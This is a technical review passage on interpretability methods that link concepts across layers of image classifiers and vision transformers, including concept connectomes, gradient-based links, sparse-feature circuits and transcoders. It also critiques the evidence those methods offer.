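The method clusters each layer separately and does not calculate how one layer affects the next. A path shows that images in one cluster tend to appear together in a cluster in a later layer. If photographs with grass share an early cluster and later fall into a dog cluster, the grass may have helped produce the dog cluster, or it may just be common in photographs of dogs. Kroeger and Bindschaedler accept this limit and describe paths as statistical correlations that complement causal work on circuits. In their experiment, the evidence that the patch caused the predictions came from changing the patch's colour. For a network with no planted shortcut, paths can help researchers choose which change to test.

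### Hair colour and ImageNet

The same researchers trained a network to sort CelebA's celebrity portraits into bald, black, blond, brown and grey hair, and divided each of four layers into five clusters. The last layer's clusters alone predicted 71% of the network's outputs, and the full paths predicted 81%. Raising the number of clusters in the last layer to 15 brought this to about 90%, where it levelled off. The path leaves out some information, including distance, since two images on either side of a cluster boundary get different cluster numbers however close they are.

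Portraits labelled "blond" followed several paths. Path 4→0→0→2 held mostly women with dark blond hair against warm, earthy backgrounds, along with several brown-haired people the network had misclassified as blond. Path 3→0→0→2 held platinum-blond people against black or white backgrounds, with no errors among the displayed images. The two paths differ only at the first clustered layer, so the researchers suggest that the network uses the colours of the whole scene as a cue. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the backgrounds.

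Paths are also less stable than predictions. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler shifted portraits by up to 5% and resized them by up to 10%, 78% of the cluster assignments stayed the same, while accuracy was 92% of its level on unaltered portraits. They interpret this as an early warning that the network's internal representation is drifting. Some of the changes may be less serious, because an image near a cluster boundary can switch clusters after a tiny change in its activations.

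For ImageNet, the researchers used 20 clusters at each of three transformer layers of a ViT-B/16 and 100 at its output. The 150,000 images followed 28,712 of the 800,000 possible paths. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the images, which the researchers see as a reason to inspect those paths first. The other 53% are harder to explain this way because they are spread over more than 27,000 paths, with an average of about three images each, which is too few for a person to tell what a path stands for.

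To name the clusters, the researchers compared paths that differed at a single layer and asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to describe the difference in a few words. Labels at the first layer included "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones". One comparison at the fifth layer produced labels for clear skies, cloudy backgrounds, natural perches and man-made perches, and one at the output produced labels for spirals of shell, coiled snakes and spindly-legged spiders. This fits the progression from colour to object found with other methods. Other labels, such as "forms" and "light", are too vague to distinguish much.

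Correlation is enough for detecting unfamiliar images, because an image with a rare path is probably unlike the training images. A variant of the method that clusters summary statistics of each layer's activations distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than three earlier methods on most measures. On CIFAR-10, when set to accept 95% of familiar images, the variant wrongly accepted 7% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 65% for the best of the other methods.

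### The Visual Concept Connectome

Clustering whole images cannot separate a truck from the road under it. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) clusters image regions instead and uses gradients to link the clusters. The method uses 50 photographs of a class to build a graph for that class in one network. The graph's nodes are concepts at chosen layers, its links have weights from 0 to 1, and it ends at the class itself.

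The method first cuts each photograph into segments, working from the top layer down. At the highest chosen layer, it groups positions with similar activations, which might divide a photograph into a truck and its surroundings. One layer down, it groups the positions inside each of those segments, so the truck might split into a cab, a crane and wheels. It repeats this down to the lowest chosen layer, and an automatic criterion sets the number of segments each time.

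Segments made this way get larger with depth, as receptive fields do. In ResNet-50, the average segment covers 4% of the image at the first of four layers and 48% at the last. Some of this growth comes from the procedure, because a segment cannot be larger than the one it was cut from. ACE, which segments photographs by colour without using the network, produces segments that cover about 2% of the image for every layer.

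The method then runs each segment through the network with everything outside it set to zero, so that the surroundings do not affect the activations. It averages these activations over all positions, sorts the segments from all 50 photographs into 25 clusters per layer, and discards clusters that contain too few images. The centroids of the remaining clusters are the concepts. A drawback of isolating the segments is that the network was not trained on such cut-outs and may respond to their edges.

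### How the interlayer score works

To link an earlier concept, such as "wheel", to a later one, such as "wheel on the road", the method adapts TCAV. It trains a CAV that points from random images towards the segments of the earlier concept. TCAV would then ask whether a small step in this direction raises a class's logit. A cluster has no logit, so Kowal and colleagues use the distance between the later layer's activations and the later concept's centroid:

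S = −(gradient of the distance to the later centroid) · (CAV of the earlier concept)

If a step towards "wheel" moves the later activations closer to "wheel on the road", the distance falls and its rate of change is negative. The minus sign makes S positive in this case. The weight of the link is the share of the later concept's segments for which S is positive:

link weight = (segments of the later concept with S > 0) ÷ (all segments of the later concept)

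The formula in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* lacks the minus sign, although the paper's text says that S should be positive when the later activations move closer to the centroid. The pseudocode in the supplement also omits it and counts a segment only if S is above 1 instead of above 0. Following the printed formula would turn a weight of 0.9 into 0.1.

Using a distance also means that a segment can count against a link even when the earlier concept excites the later neuron. Suppose a later layer has a single neuron that computes wheel + window, and the centroid of its "car" cluster is 3. In a segment where wheel and window are both 1, the neuron's output is 2, which is 1 away from the centroid. Raising wheel to 1.1 reduces the distance to 0.9, so S is 1. In a segment where both are 2, the output is 4, and raising wheel to 2.1 increases the distance from 1 to 1.1, so S is −1. The output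 rises by 0.1 in both segments, but in the second it has already passed the centroid. A centroid is the average of its cluster, so in a layer this simple about half the segments could lie beyond it, and a genuine link could get a weight near 0.5.

A real layer has nonlinear steps and hundreds of channels, which make the effect harder to predict. To remove chance results, Kowal and colleagues recalculate each score with 20 sets of random images and keep only links that differ significantly from 0.5. Even so, the average weights in ResNet-50 are close to 0.5 for links from the first three of the four layers (0.41, 0.55 and 0.48). They rise to 0.92 for links from the last layer to the class.

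The method calculates the last links differently, as ordinary TCAV scores for a logit, so the jump does not mean that they are twice as strong. Because ResNet-50 ends with the same averaging and weighted sum as GoogLeNet, each of these scores can only be 0 or 1. An average of 0.92 therefore means roughly that nine in ten of the last layer's concepts point towards the class, whether strongly or weakly.

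### Tests of the concepts and of the links

Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts by suppressing them. For 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, they picked one random concept in each of four layers and subtracted its direction from the activations in increasing amounts. Accuracy on the class fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. In MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.24 for concepts and 0.32 for random directions, where a smaller area means accuracy fell faster.

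The directions therefore affect the network's output. However, random directions are a weak baseline, because most of them in a large activation space correspond to nothing the network uses. Subtracting a concept found for another class would have been a stricter comparison, and would have shown whether the concepts matter to this class in particular.

The researchers tested the links separately, because suppressing single concepts does not test them. They averaged the weights along every route from a concept up to the class. They also showed the network the concept's segments on their own and added up the logits for the class. Concepts with higher average weights had higher total logits in both convolutional networks and transformers.

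Depth alone could produce some of this correlation. With ResNet-50's average weights, a route from the last layer has a strength of 0.92, while a route from the first layer averages four links and has a strength of 0.59. Segments from the last layer also cover about half the photograph, compared with a twenty-fifth for those from the first layer, so they naturally give higher logits. A correlation among concepts from the same layer would be better evidence for the links.

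### How the number of concepts changes with depth

In graphs that cover every layer, the number of concepts per class rises to about 20 at 30–40% of the network's depth, then falls to about two in the final layer. Kowal and colleagues found this pattern in VGG-16, MobileNetV3 and the vision transformer MViT, averaging over ten classes. The final two concepts are usually the object and its background. The number of links per concept also falls, from 5–15 to about two.

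These counts are for one class at a time. The final layer has to distinguish 1,000 classes, so it contains far more than two concepts, but 50 photographs of tow trucks use only a small part of it. The settings also affect the counts. Each layer starts with 25 clusters, so the count can't go much higher than the observed peak, and the rule for discarding small clusters varies with the number of segments in the layer. The drop in the count is large enough that these settings probably don't fully explain it, but the figure of 20 is approximate.

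In graphs of four layers, the number of links per concept falls steadily in the convolutional networks but stays about the same in the transformers until the last layer. Concepts in the late layers of the convolutional networks tend to cover the entire object or the entire background. ViT-B still has some late concepts that cover small patches and others that cover the whole image, as one would expect when attention connects distant patches from the first layer.

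The weights of the last links also vary more in transformers. Kowal and colleagues take this to mean that transformers are better at distinguishing which earlier concepts matter, and suggest that this may explain their higher accuracy. The choice of layers could also explain the difference in variation. In ViT-B, the highest layer they analysed is the eleventh of 12, so one more round of attention lies between it and the logit, and TCAV scores can take any value from 0 to 1. In ResNet-50, only a weighted sum separates the highest analysed layer from the logit, so each score must be either 0 or 1.

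Both architecture and training affect the concepts a network forms. Versions of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 trained without labels, or on images with altered textures, had fewer concepts in their early layers. The researchers attribute this to training that discourages reliance on colour and texture.

### Tow trucks, jays and a misread tricycle

The graph for "tow truck" in VGG-16 covers all 13 convolutional layers. Concepts for oriented patterns and the colour brown in the first layer feed a concept for green and brown oriented patterns in the second. In the eighth layer, one concept shows wheels and another shows asphalt, and both feed "wheel on the road" in the ninth. The last layer has two concepts with strong links to the class. One shows tow trucks, and the other shows roads, trees, people and the cars being towed.

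"Wheel on the road" is a useful find because nobody would have thought to list it as a concept in advance. It resembles the car neuron in InceptionV1, but Olah and colleagues could read the arrangement of wheels and windows from that neuron's weights. Each connectome link is a single number, so the links show that wheels and asphalt contribute to the concept, but not whether the wheel must be on top of the asphalt.

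Kowal and colleagues analysed three layers of GoogLeNet for the class "jay". Colours and bird parts in an early layer feed concepts for bird parts, branches and green leaves in mixed4c. All of these mixed4c concepts feed the bird concepts in mixed5b, but only the branches and leaves feed the background concepts there. The network thus uses the surroundings both to build its late bird concepts and as separate evidence in the final decision.

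Mixed5b has one concept for blue jays and another for other jays. ImageNet has a single "jay" class, so the training labels did not require this distinction. The final weighted sum can add both kinds of evidence to the same logit, so the network doesn't need to merge them earlier. An explanation that gave only the total evidence for "jay" would hide the difference.

Comparing the graphs of two classes can help locate an error. When ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw, the researchers checked whether each image segment lay closer to a concept in the tricycle graph or in the rickshaw graph. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but the background and a collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second of the four layers to the last. In a photograph of a church that the network misclassified as a vault, the door matched a church concept, while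 the cement frame around it matched a vault concept.

The late matches are unsurprising, since a network that outputs "rickshaw" will probably have activations close to those of rickshaws just before its output. The early matches are more informative, because they suggest that the hood had already begun to shift the activations towards the wrong class in the second layer. Kowal and colleagues say only that these concepts may have caused the error. A simple test would be to cover the hood and run the network again.

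*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) objects that the connectome's concepts do not match the network's own structure, making it hard to tell exactly where a concept emerges. A centroid is spread over all of a layer's channels, so the graph cannot be used to identify the neurons or weights behind a link. The paper also criticises the restriction to concepts relevant to one class.

### Links that measure an amount

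Kim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose the Model*, look for concepts across all of ImageNet's classes at once. From each of the 50,000 validation images, they take the activation vector at one position per layer of ResNet-50. They are more likely to choose positions that contribute more to the output, because a random choice would mostly pick background. They then split each layer's vectors into two clusters and keep splitting until the layer has eight times as many clusters as channels. The cluster centroids are the concepts, and a regression that favours using few concepts rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of them.

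For the links, they extend integrated gradients from the final logit to concepts in any later layer, and call the result generalised integrated gradients. All the concepts in the earlier layer grow together from zero to their actual strengths, and the method tracks the strength of the later concept:

link = (strength of the earlier concept) × (average gradient of the later concept's strength along the way)

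It calculates this at every position and adds up the results. In the network where car = ReLU(wheel + window − 1), with wheel and window both at 1, each gets a link of 0.5 to the car concept, and the two links add up to the car's strength of 1. A concept that barely affects the car gets a link close to zero, whereas the connectome could give it a weight of 1 if the tiny effect always had the same sign. But the links describe the weighted sum of concepts, so they miss anything in the real activations that the sum doesn't reproduce.

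To test the links, Kim, Han and colleagues removed concepts from one layer in order of their link to a concept in a later layer, such as "dog nose", and measured how strongly the later layer still represented that concept at its strongest position. The later concept's strength fell much faster than when they removed concepts in random order. When they started with no concepts in the earlier layer and added the most strongly linked ones first, the later concept's strength sometimes rose above its original level, then returned to it once they added the concepts with negative links. The network therefore also uses concepts that weaken the later concept.

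This is direct evidence about links between layers, which the connectome's tests do not provide. It covers only 20 images and the five most important later concepts in each, and the comparison is again with a random order, which is easy to beat. Removing the strongest concepts first, regardless of their links, would show how much the gradients add.

The concepts come from all classes, so the method can show which concepts different classes share. A "bird chest" concept contributes to both the house finch and the junco, two small birds. In a lower layer, a "round head" concept also contributes to the junco, although the image that best matches it shows a girl's head. The graph for "foxhound" runs from an eye concept through a "rounded cone" to a dog's leg and then a dog's body. The image that best matches the rounded cone shows a folded arm. In these cases, the middle layers seem to contain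 general shapes that become parts of a dog or a bird only in combination with other concepts, so naming a concept after its best-matching image would be misleading.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) describes a similar graph, whose links again measure how much a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later one. It also connects each concept to the pixels that support it.

### Links from correlations

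*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) links concepts from a list that people wrote in advance between individual filters. For each filter, the method generates an image of the pattern the filter has learned, blends it into a photograph, and runs the result through the network. An attention module trained with the network then scores every concept on the list. For example, the method links "cornered shape" at a filter in one layer to "digit 7" at a filter in the next if both score high for the same photographs.

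It measures the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the photographs on the two scores:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of photographs. If four photographs rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one concept and 1, 2, 4, 3 on the other, the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. The method ignores the sign, so a concept that suppresses another can get the same link as one that helps to build it. It then rescales each concept's links to add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities of moving from one concept to the next. Rescaling hides how weak the links are, because correlations of 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.8 and 0.2, the same values as links that started at 0.8 and 0.2.

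The table compares what the same number would mean in each method, before any such rescaling.

| Method | Source of the concepts | Meaning of a link of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Concept Connectome | Regions in photographs of one class | For 80% of the later concept's segments, a small step towards the earlier concept reduces the distance to the later centroid |
| Generalised integrated gradients | Activations from all classes | The earlier concept adds 0.8 to the later concept's strength |
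| ConceptFlow | A list written in advance | The two concepts' scores rank the photographs in similar or opposite orders |

Mu and colleagues tried ConceptFlow on two small networks. A three-layer network sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. For the digit 7, vertical strokes and curves led to a cornered shape, which led to "digit 7". A five-layer network sorted animals into carnivores and herbivores. For seals, "black" and "furry" led to body parts such as tails and claws, then to "muscle" and "fast", and finally to "seal". These sequences are easy to follow, partly because the researchers had arranged their list of concepts in levels from simple to complex. Many links also ran from complex concepts to simple ones, and most pairs of linked filters had links of both kinds.

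Unlike cluster paths, these correlations were tested on the network itself. The researchers deleted connections between filters that the method had linked, then compared the loss of accuracy with that from deleting other connections. In the digit network, accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance, after they removed around 30% of the connections. When they removed only connections without conceptual links, accuracy was still about 60% with nearly 95% of those gone. The method had therefore found pairs of filters that the digit network depends on, although deleting a connection does not show that it carried "cornered shape" in particular.

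The animal network gave a less clear result. Deleting the linked connections did not cause the steepest fall in accuracy, but it eventually reduced accuracy to about 40%, compared with about 60% for the other kinds of deletion. Mu and colleagues note that this is worse than guessing and conclude that the deletions destroyed essential semantic structure. But about 60% of the images belonged to one class and 40% to the other, so a broken network that gives the same answer for every image scores about 60% or 40%, depending on which answer it gives.

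## Circuits of sparse features in vision transformers

A sparse autoencoder gives each layer its own dictionary of features but does not connect one layer's features to the next layer's. To connect them in vision transformers, some researchers use gradients to link features in neighbouring layers, while others train transcoders, models whose weights contain some of the links directly.

### The residual replacement model

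*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* builds its circuits from sparse features of the residual stream. Each node is one feature in one layer, and links join features in adjacent layers. Each layer also has an error node for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The graph has no nodes for attention heads or MLP units. Their outputs all go into the residual stream, so the links show their combined effect but not which of them produced it.

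The strength of a link comes from attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of an ablation without running it:

link from u to d = (gradient of the class score with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u) × (u − u′)

u and d are the activations of the earlier and later features, and u′ is the earlier feature's median activation across the dataset. The class score is the class's logit minus the average logit of all classes, so raising every logit equally doesn't change it. Suppose "round" has an activation of 3 and a median of 1. If "round fruit" rises by 0.5 for each unit of "round", and the Granny Smith score rises by 2 for each unit of "round fruit", the link is 2 × 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 2. This includes only the part of the effect of "round" that passes through "round fruit".

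ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, so each pair of features could have 197 × 197 = 38,809 separate links. The researchers combine the tokens, leaving one number per pair of features. Their calculation never computes the separate links, which makes it about 200 times faster and lets it finish in a few seconds per photograph. Because the tokens are combined, a link does not show where in the photograph either feature was active.

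To find a circuit, the method works backwards from the class:

1. In the last layer, it keeps the k features that contribute most to the class score.
2. In the layer before, it keeps the k features with the strongest total links to the features it has already kept.
3. It repeats the second step down to the first layer.

Earlier methods for language models ranked a feature by its links to all later features. Suppose the links from "fur" total 5, of which 1 goes to features already in the circuit, while the links from "leaf" total 3, all to features already in the circuit. The earlier methods would choose "fur", but this method chooses "leaf".

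Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, partly because of attention and normalisation. Normalisation divides a layer's activations by a measure of their overall size. In a simplified example, dividing activations of 3 and 4 by their length, 5, gives 0.6 and 0.8. If the output is the first of these values, raising the second activation lowers the output because it increases the length. Multiplying each activation by its gradient therefore gives about 0.38 for the first and −0.38 for the second, which sum to zero even though the output is 0.6. If we treat the length as a fixed number, the first activation gets 0.6 and the second gets zero.

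The researchers corrected the gradients with LibraGrad, an existing method that removes or rescales the troublesome paths in the backward pass, so that the contributions of the activations and the network's constants add up to the output. They extended the method to the autoencoders, which also normalise their inputs.

### Faithfulness and causality

Faithfulness measures how much of the class score remains when only the circuit's features keep their real activations:

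faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with an empty circuit) ÷ (score with the full model − score with an empty circuit)

If the full model scores 10, an empty circuit scores 2 and the chosen circuit scores 8, faithfulness is (8 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 75%. The researchers measured faithfulness on 1,500 ImageNet photographs for circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, and summarised the results as the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

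They also measured what they call causality by removing the circuit's features in one layer and recording how far the activations of its features in later layers fell. For example, if the activation of "round fruit" drops from 4 to 2, the fall is 50%. They did not calculate this for neurons because the measure requires activations that are never negative.

The table gives the results for the transformer trained on ImageNet's labels.

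| Circuit | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | Not measured |
| Selected neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4% | Not measured |
| Random features | 30.2% | 35.6% |
| Features ranked by all their links | 64.9% | 46.9% |
| Features ranked by links into the circuit | 74.2% | 48.6% |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 54.5% |

Sparse features clearly beat neurons, although the comparison may favour sparse features somewhat because a single error node can hold everything that a layer's autoencoder missed. The full method also reached 85.1% faithfulness on DINOv2 and 82.3% on CLIP. Random circuits score well above zero because the largest ones contain nearly every feature. For the same reason, the 94.1% figure describes how quickly the score recovers as circuits grow, not the faithfulness of the paper's diagrams, which show three features per layer.

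The selected features beat random ones by 64 percentage points on faithfulness but by only 19 on causality. Faithfulness depends only on the final score, so a circuit can contain the right features and still miss much of what activates them. If "round fruit" keeps half its activation after the circuit's earlier features are removed, something outside those features is supplying that half. The causality score of 54.5% is an average over circuit sizes, including very small circuits whose removal can't have much effect, so it does not mean that every circuit misses 45.5% of the causes.

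Higher causality does not guarantee higher faithfulness, as results from a rival method, Cross-Layer Attribution, show. That method, designed for convolutional networks, selects units by their effect on later layers rather than on the class. The researchers rebuilt it from its published description because no code was available. On the supervised transformer, it had slightly higher causality than their own method (57.2%) but much lower faithfulness (56.3%). The features listed in one of their own circuits therefore deserve more confidence than the connections between them.

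### From green to Granny Smith

The circuit drawn for one photograph of a Granny Smith apple includes three features from each layer of ViT-B/16, with layers numbered from zero. In layers 0 to 5, the features mainly respond to green. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6 and develop into features for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature appears that responds only to Granny Smiths. It persists to the last layer, where it contributes most to the class.

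This order is expected, but the residual stream can carry a feature forward, so the network may not be rebuilding the apple at every step. To check, the researchers compared the directions of features in neighbouring layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For each feature in the circuit, the most similar feature in the next layer was also in the circuit. In most layers, the strongest links also joined the most similar features, so much of the circuit consists of the same concepts carried forward.

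There were three exceptions. Between layers 3 and 4, two features had similar links to the same later feature. Their directions had similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 to the later feature's direction, while their combined direction had a similarity of 0.62. The researchers take this as a sign that the two features jointly build the later one. But the closest single feature in layer 3 had a similarity of 0.68, so the directions alone don't establish that.

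The other exceptions were between layers 0 and 1 and between layers 8 and 9, where the error node appeared to play a large part. The step from layer 8 to layer 9 produces the Granny Smith feature. The researchers say this feature combines colour and shape, which fits the features that come before it. But it depends partly on activation that the autoencoder could not express as features, so the circuit does not fully explain how it forms.

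A circuit for one photograph does not describe the whole class. The researchers compared the 100 most important features per layer for pairs of photographs, correcting for the overlap expected by chance. Photographs of the same class shared more features in later layers than in earlier ones, while photographs of different classes shared few in either. Photographs of a Granny Smith in a bowl and one on a tree may therefore activate similar late features through different early ones. The researchers warn that averaging the circuits of a class may not give a meaningful result, because photographs of the same class can have different circuits.

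Their other examples depend more on parts. For a tabby cat, fur texture and whiskers appear early. Features for whiskers and an eye in layer 8 feed into a cat-face feature in layer 9. Stripes and animal fur also appear in layer 9 and help form a tabby feature in layer 10. For a freight car, the last feature takes input from features for a container, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti is a spurious feature, and the circuit includes it even though no one listed it in advance.

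### Curves in a transformer

The same method can explain a feature instead of a class, using the feature's activation in place of the class score. In layer 3 of ViT-B/16, one feature responds to the upper half of a curve. Its circuit starts with colour contrasts in layer 0, which feed a line feature in layer 1 and then a curve feature in layer 2. The line and curve features both feed the layer 3 feature. DINOv2 and CLIP have similar circuits.

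Olah and colleagues found the same sequence in InceptionV1, which is some evidence that different architectures learn similar circuits. It does not meet their standard of a matching pattern of weights, because the transformer's links combine all positions and do not show how the lines must be arranged.

Position features also build on one another. Layer-0 features for small areas of the image combine into layer-1 features for broader areas, which help a layer-3 feature respond to the left side of an object. The error node in layer 2 also contributes to this layer-3 feature, so the feature's circuit is incomplete too.

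### Transcoders

All these links come from gradients for one photograph and may not hold for others. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) raises this problem for language models. A feature for Polish surnames may help activate a later feature in one sentence, but the later feature might also respond to English surnames, or fail to respond to Polish ones in another sentence.

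An autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP block does to them. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. When one feature feeds another directly through the residual stream, its effect is approximately:

effect = (activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

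The activation depends on the image, but the product of the two vectors is fixed once training ends, so researchers can read part of the circuit from the weights.

A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature write to its own layer and to every later one. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, describe it with two equations:

z(l) = φ(W_enc(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) · z(1) + W_dec(2→l) · z(2) + … + W_dec(l→l) · z(l)

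The input to the MLP in layer l is x(l), and the encoder matrix W_enc(l) turns it into one score per feature. The function φ sets scores below a learned threshold to zero, which gives the feature activations z(l). The prediction ŷ(l) of the MLP's output is a sum of contributions from the features in that layer and all earlier layers. Training reduces the squared prediction error in every layer and penalizes active features. Chen and colleagues chose a setting with 6,144 features and a sparsity level of 35. Using more features, or allowing more to be active at once, improved the reconstruction but made the features less interpretable on their measure.

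### Global circuits

A global circuit describes links that the model tends to use in general. For an earlier feature s and a later feature t, Chen and colleagues add up the vectors that s writes to the layers in between and multiply the result by t's encoder vector:

w(s→t) = (sum of the decoder vectors of s) · (encoder vector of t)

Suppose "wheel" writes (1, 0) to one layer and (1, 1) to the next, for a total of (2, 1). If the encoder vector of "bus" is (2, 1), the weight is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

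These raw weights can mislead. A layer has thousands of features but only 768 dimensions, so the vectors of unrelated features can overlap. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how often the two features are active together:

ŵ(s→t) = (share of cases in which s and t are both active) × w(s→t)

If "wheel" has a raw weight of 5 to "bus" and both are active in 4% of cases, the corrected weight is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2. If "snow" has a raw weight of 8 to "bus" but both are active in only 0.1% of cases, the corrected weight is 0.008. The raw weights would rank snow above wheels. The corrected circuit depends on the images as well as the weights, so a different collection of images could change it.

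Chen and colleagues build a small circuit for a class by starting with the last-layer features that its images activate most strongly. They then add the earlier features most strongly linked to these and repeat this down through the layers. They tested the circuits of 50 random ImageNet classes by replacing the activations of ten important concepts with their averages.

| Concepts ablated | CLIP accuracy | DINO accuracy | Supervised accuracy |
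|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten random concepts | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by weight × co-activation | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Combining weights with co-activation identified more important concepts than either did alone. This is the most useful comparison in the table. Random concepts are a weak baseline because most are inactive for any given image, so removing them should do little. The drop from 0.60 to 0.22 for CLIP is large, but the evidence for DINO is weaker. Its combined weights beat the raw ones by only 0.05, which is less than the 0.06 shift in CLIP's accuracy from ablating random concepts.

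The test shows that the chosen concepts matter to the class, but it does not test the links between them. Ablating "wheel" could lower accuracy through a route missing from the circuit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their global graphs do not fully capture causal relations.

### The school bus

An instance circuit describes how the network processed a particular image. Chen and colleagues calculate each link between two features by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the gradient of the later feature with respect to that activation. They sum these values over all positions and keep only the most influential features and links.

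The circuit for a school bus in CLIP ViT-B/32 starts with colours and textures, such as "blue" and "grid". These lead to parts such as wheels and windows, then to "working vehicle" and "school bus". The links combine all positions, so a person would have to check the map of where the "blue" feature was active to see what the blue belongs to.

In all three models, transcoder circuits were more faithful than circuits made from sparse autoencoders with the same dictionary size and sparsity. The average improvement in CLIP was 24.4%. This result can't be compared directly with the residual replacement model's 94.1%, because Chen and colleagues combined the images of each class, whereas the 94.1% comes from circuits for single photographs.

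### Comparing three kinds of training

Chen and colleagues also added up the global weights between each pair of layers in three versions of ViT-B/16. CLIP, trained on images paired with text, had dense links among its deep layers and relatively weak ones in the middle. DINO, trained on images alone, had its strongest links between shallow and middle layers. The version trained on ImageNet's labels had links mainly between neighbouring layers, and it already had a "cat" feature in layer 8.

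They suggest that these patterns explain why CLIP generalises well and why DINO does well at tasks that require an output for every part of an image. Both suggestions are plausible, but the comparison cannot test them because CLIP and DINO learned from different images as well as by different methods, and each pattern comes from a transcoder that only approximates its network. Training several transcoders on each network would show how much of the difference remains when the transcoder changes.

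These differences do not contradict the annotation study, because networks can have similar kinds of features at each depth and still link them differently.

### Replacing the MLPs

A circuit made from transcoder features describes the network only as well as the transcoder imitates it. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested how well a transcoder imitates CLIP by replacing CLIP's MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions. Later layers received these predictions as input, so errors could build up. To classify an image, CLIP compares its final CLS token with text descriptions of the classes and picks the closest.

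The table shows accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the original ViT-B/32 scored 80.4%. The per-layer transcoders predict each MLP's output from that layer's features alone.

| MLP outputs replaced | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token, all 12 layers | 80.5% | 80.9% |
| All tokens, last five layers | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| All tokens, all 12 layers | 70.1% | 68.9% |

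The transcoders work well for the CLS token and in late layers, but not for the patches in early layers. Replacing only the CLS token's outputs is an easier test, because the patch tokens keep their original MLPs and attention can still pass their information to the CLS token. A circuit that traces an object back to colours and textures depends on patch features from the early layers, where the transcoders imitate the MLPs least accurately. ViT-B/16, which cuts the image into smaller patches, lost less accuracy in most settings.

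Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured how much each earlier layer contributes to a predicted MLP output. They take the dot product of the layer's contribution and the whole prediction, then divide by the prediction's squared length. If the prediction is (3, 4) and one layer contributes (3, 0), that layer's share is 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36. Most of the prediction for patch tokens came from features in the same layer, while the prediction for the CLS token came from many layers.

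Ablations support these scores. In the last layer, removing the highest-scoring contribution reduced accuracy on the ImageNet subset from 80.5% to 74.9%. Keeping only the four highest-scoring contributions gave an accuracy of 80.6%, so the other eight were hardly needed.

However, the scores describe the transcoder and not necessarily the network's own steps. An MLP in layer 11 reads only the residual stream at layer 11. The transcoder can predict that MLP's output directly from features in layer 2, even if the network transforms those features several times in between. A direct link from layer 2 to layer 11 may therefore hide a chain of intermediate concepts.

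### Icons for abstract concepts

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, studied how a vision transformer recognises abstract concepts such as "angry", which lack the visible parts that apples and buses have. They suspected that the model relies on concrete things that conventionally stand for a concept, such as fire and an upset face for anger.

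They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and traced circuits for 3,000 of them, split equally among icons with no written label, icons that were mainly a label, and icons that combined a label with a picture. CLIP picked the right concept for 74.3% of the icons, and for 72.9% when transcoders replaced all 12 MLPs. These per-layer transcoders imitate the network more closely than those of Chatzoudis and colleagues, but they are much less sparse, with 1,024 features active at a time instead of 128.

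The circuits contained 162 features per icon on average. To measure a feature's importance, Ding and colleagues give the class a credit of 1 and pass it backwards in proportion to the positive links. If "fire" has a link of 3 to "angry" and "face" has a link of 1, "fire" receives 0.75 and "face" receives 0.25. The method then divides the 0.75 among the features that feed into "fire". Because it ignores negative links, it cannot show evidence against a concept.

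Colours, shapes and textures received most of the credit throughout the network, but the shares for objects, written text and abstract concepts rose gradually with depth. Not all routes to a concept moved steadily closer to it in meaning. Some began close, moved away and came back, while others stayed about equally close throughout, so the tidy progression in the Granny Smith circuit may not be typical of harder concepts.

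CLIP processed icons with written labels through a different route, in which strokes and other simple patterns led to features for fonts and text. In an icon of the word "bang", for example, black strokes led to a cartoon-like feature, then to "font" and finally to "bang". This route was much weaker in DINOv2, which learned without text.

The way features are named makes some of these routes look more convincing than they are. Ding and colleagues had a language model list the things in each icon and correlated each feature's activations with those lists. They allowed only names of things present in the icon, so a feature in an "angry" icon could be called "fire" only if the icon contained fire. But most things in an icon for anger suggest anger anyway, so a name can seem to explain the class even when it describes the feature poorly. *Inside the Visual Mind* (2026) also identifies subjective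 interpretation as an obstacle to using sparse autoencoders in vision transformers.

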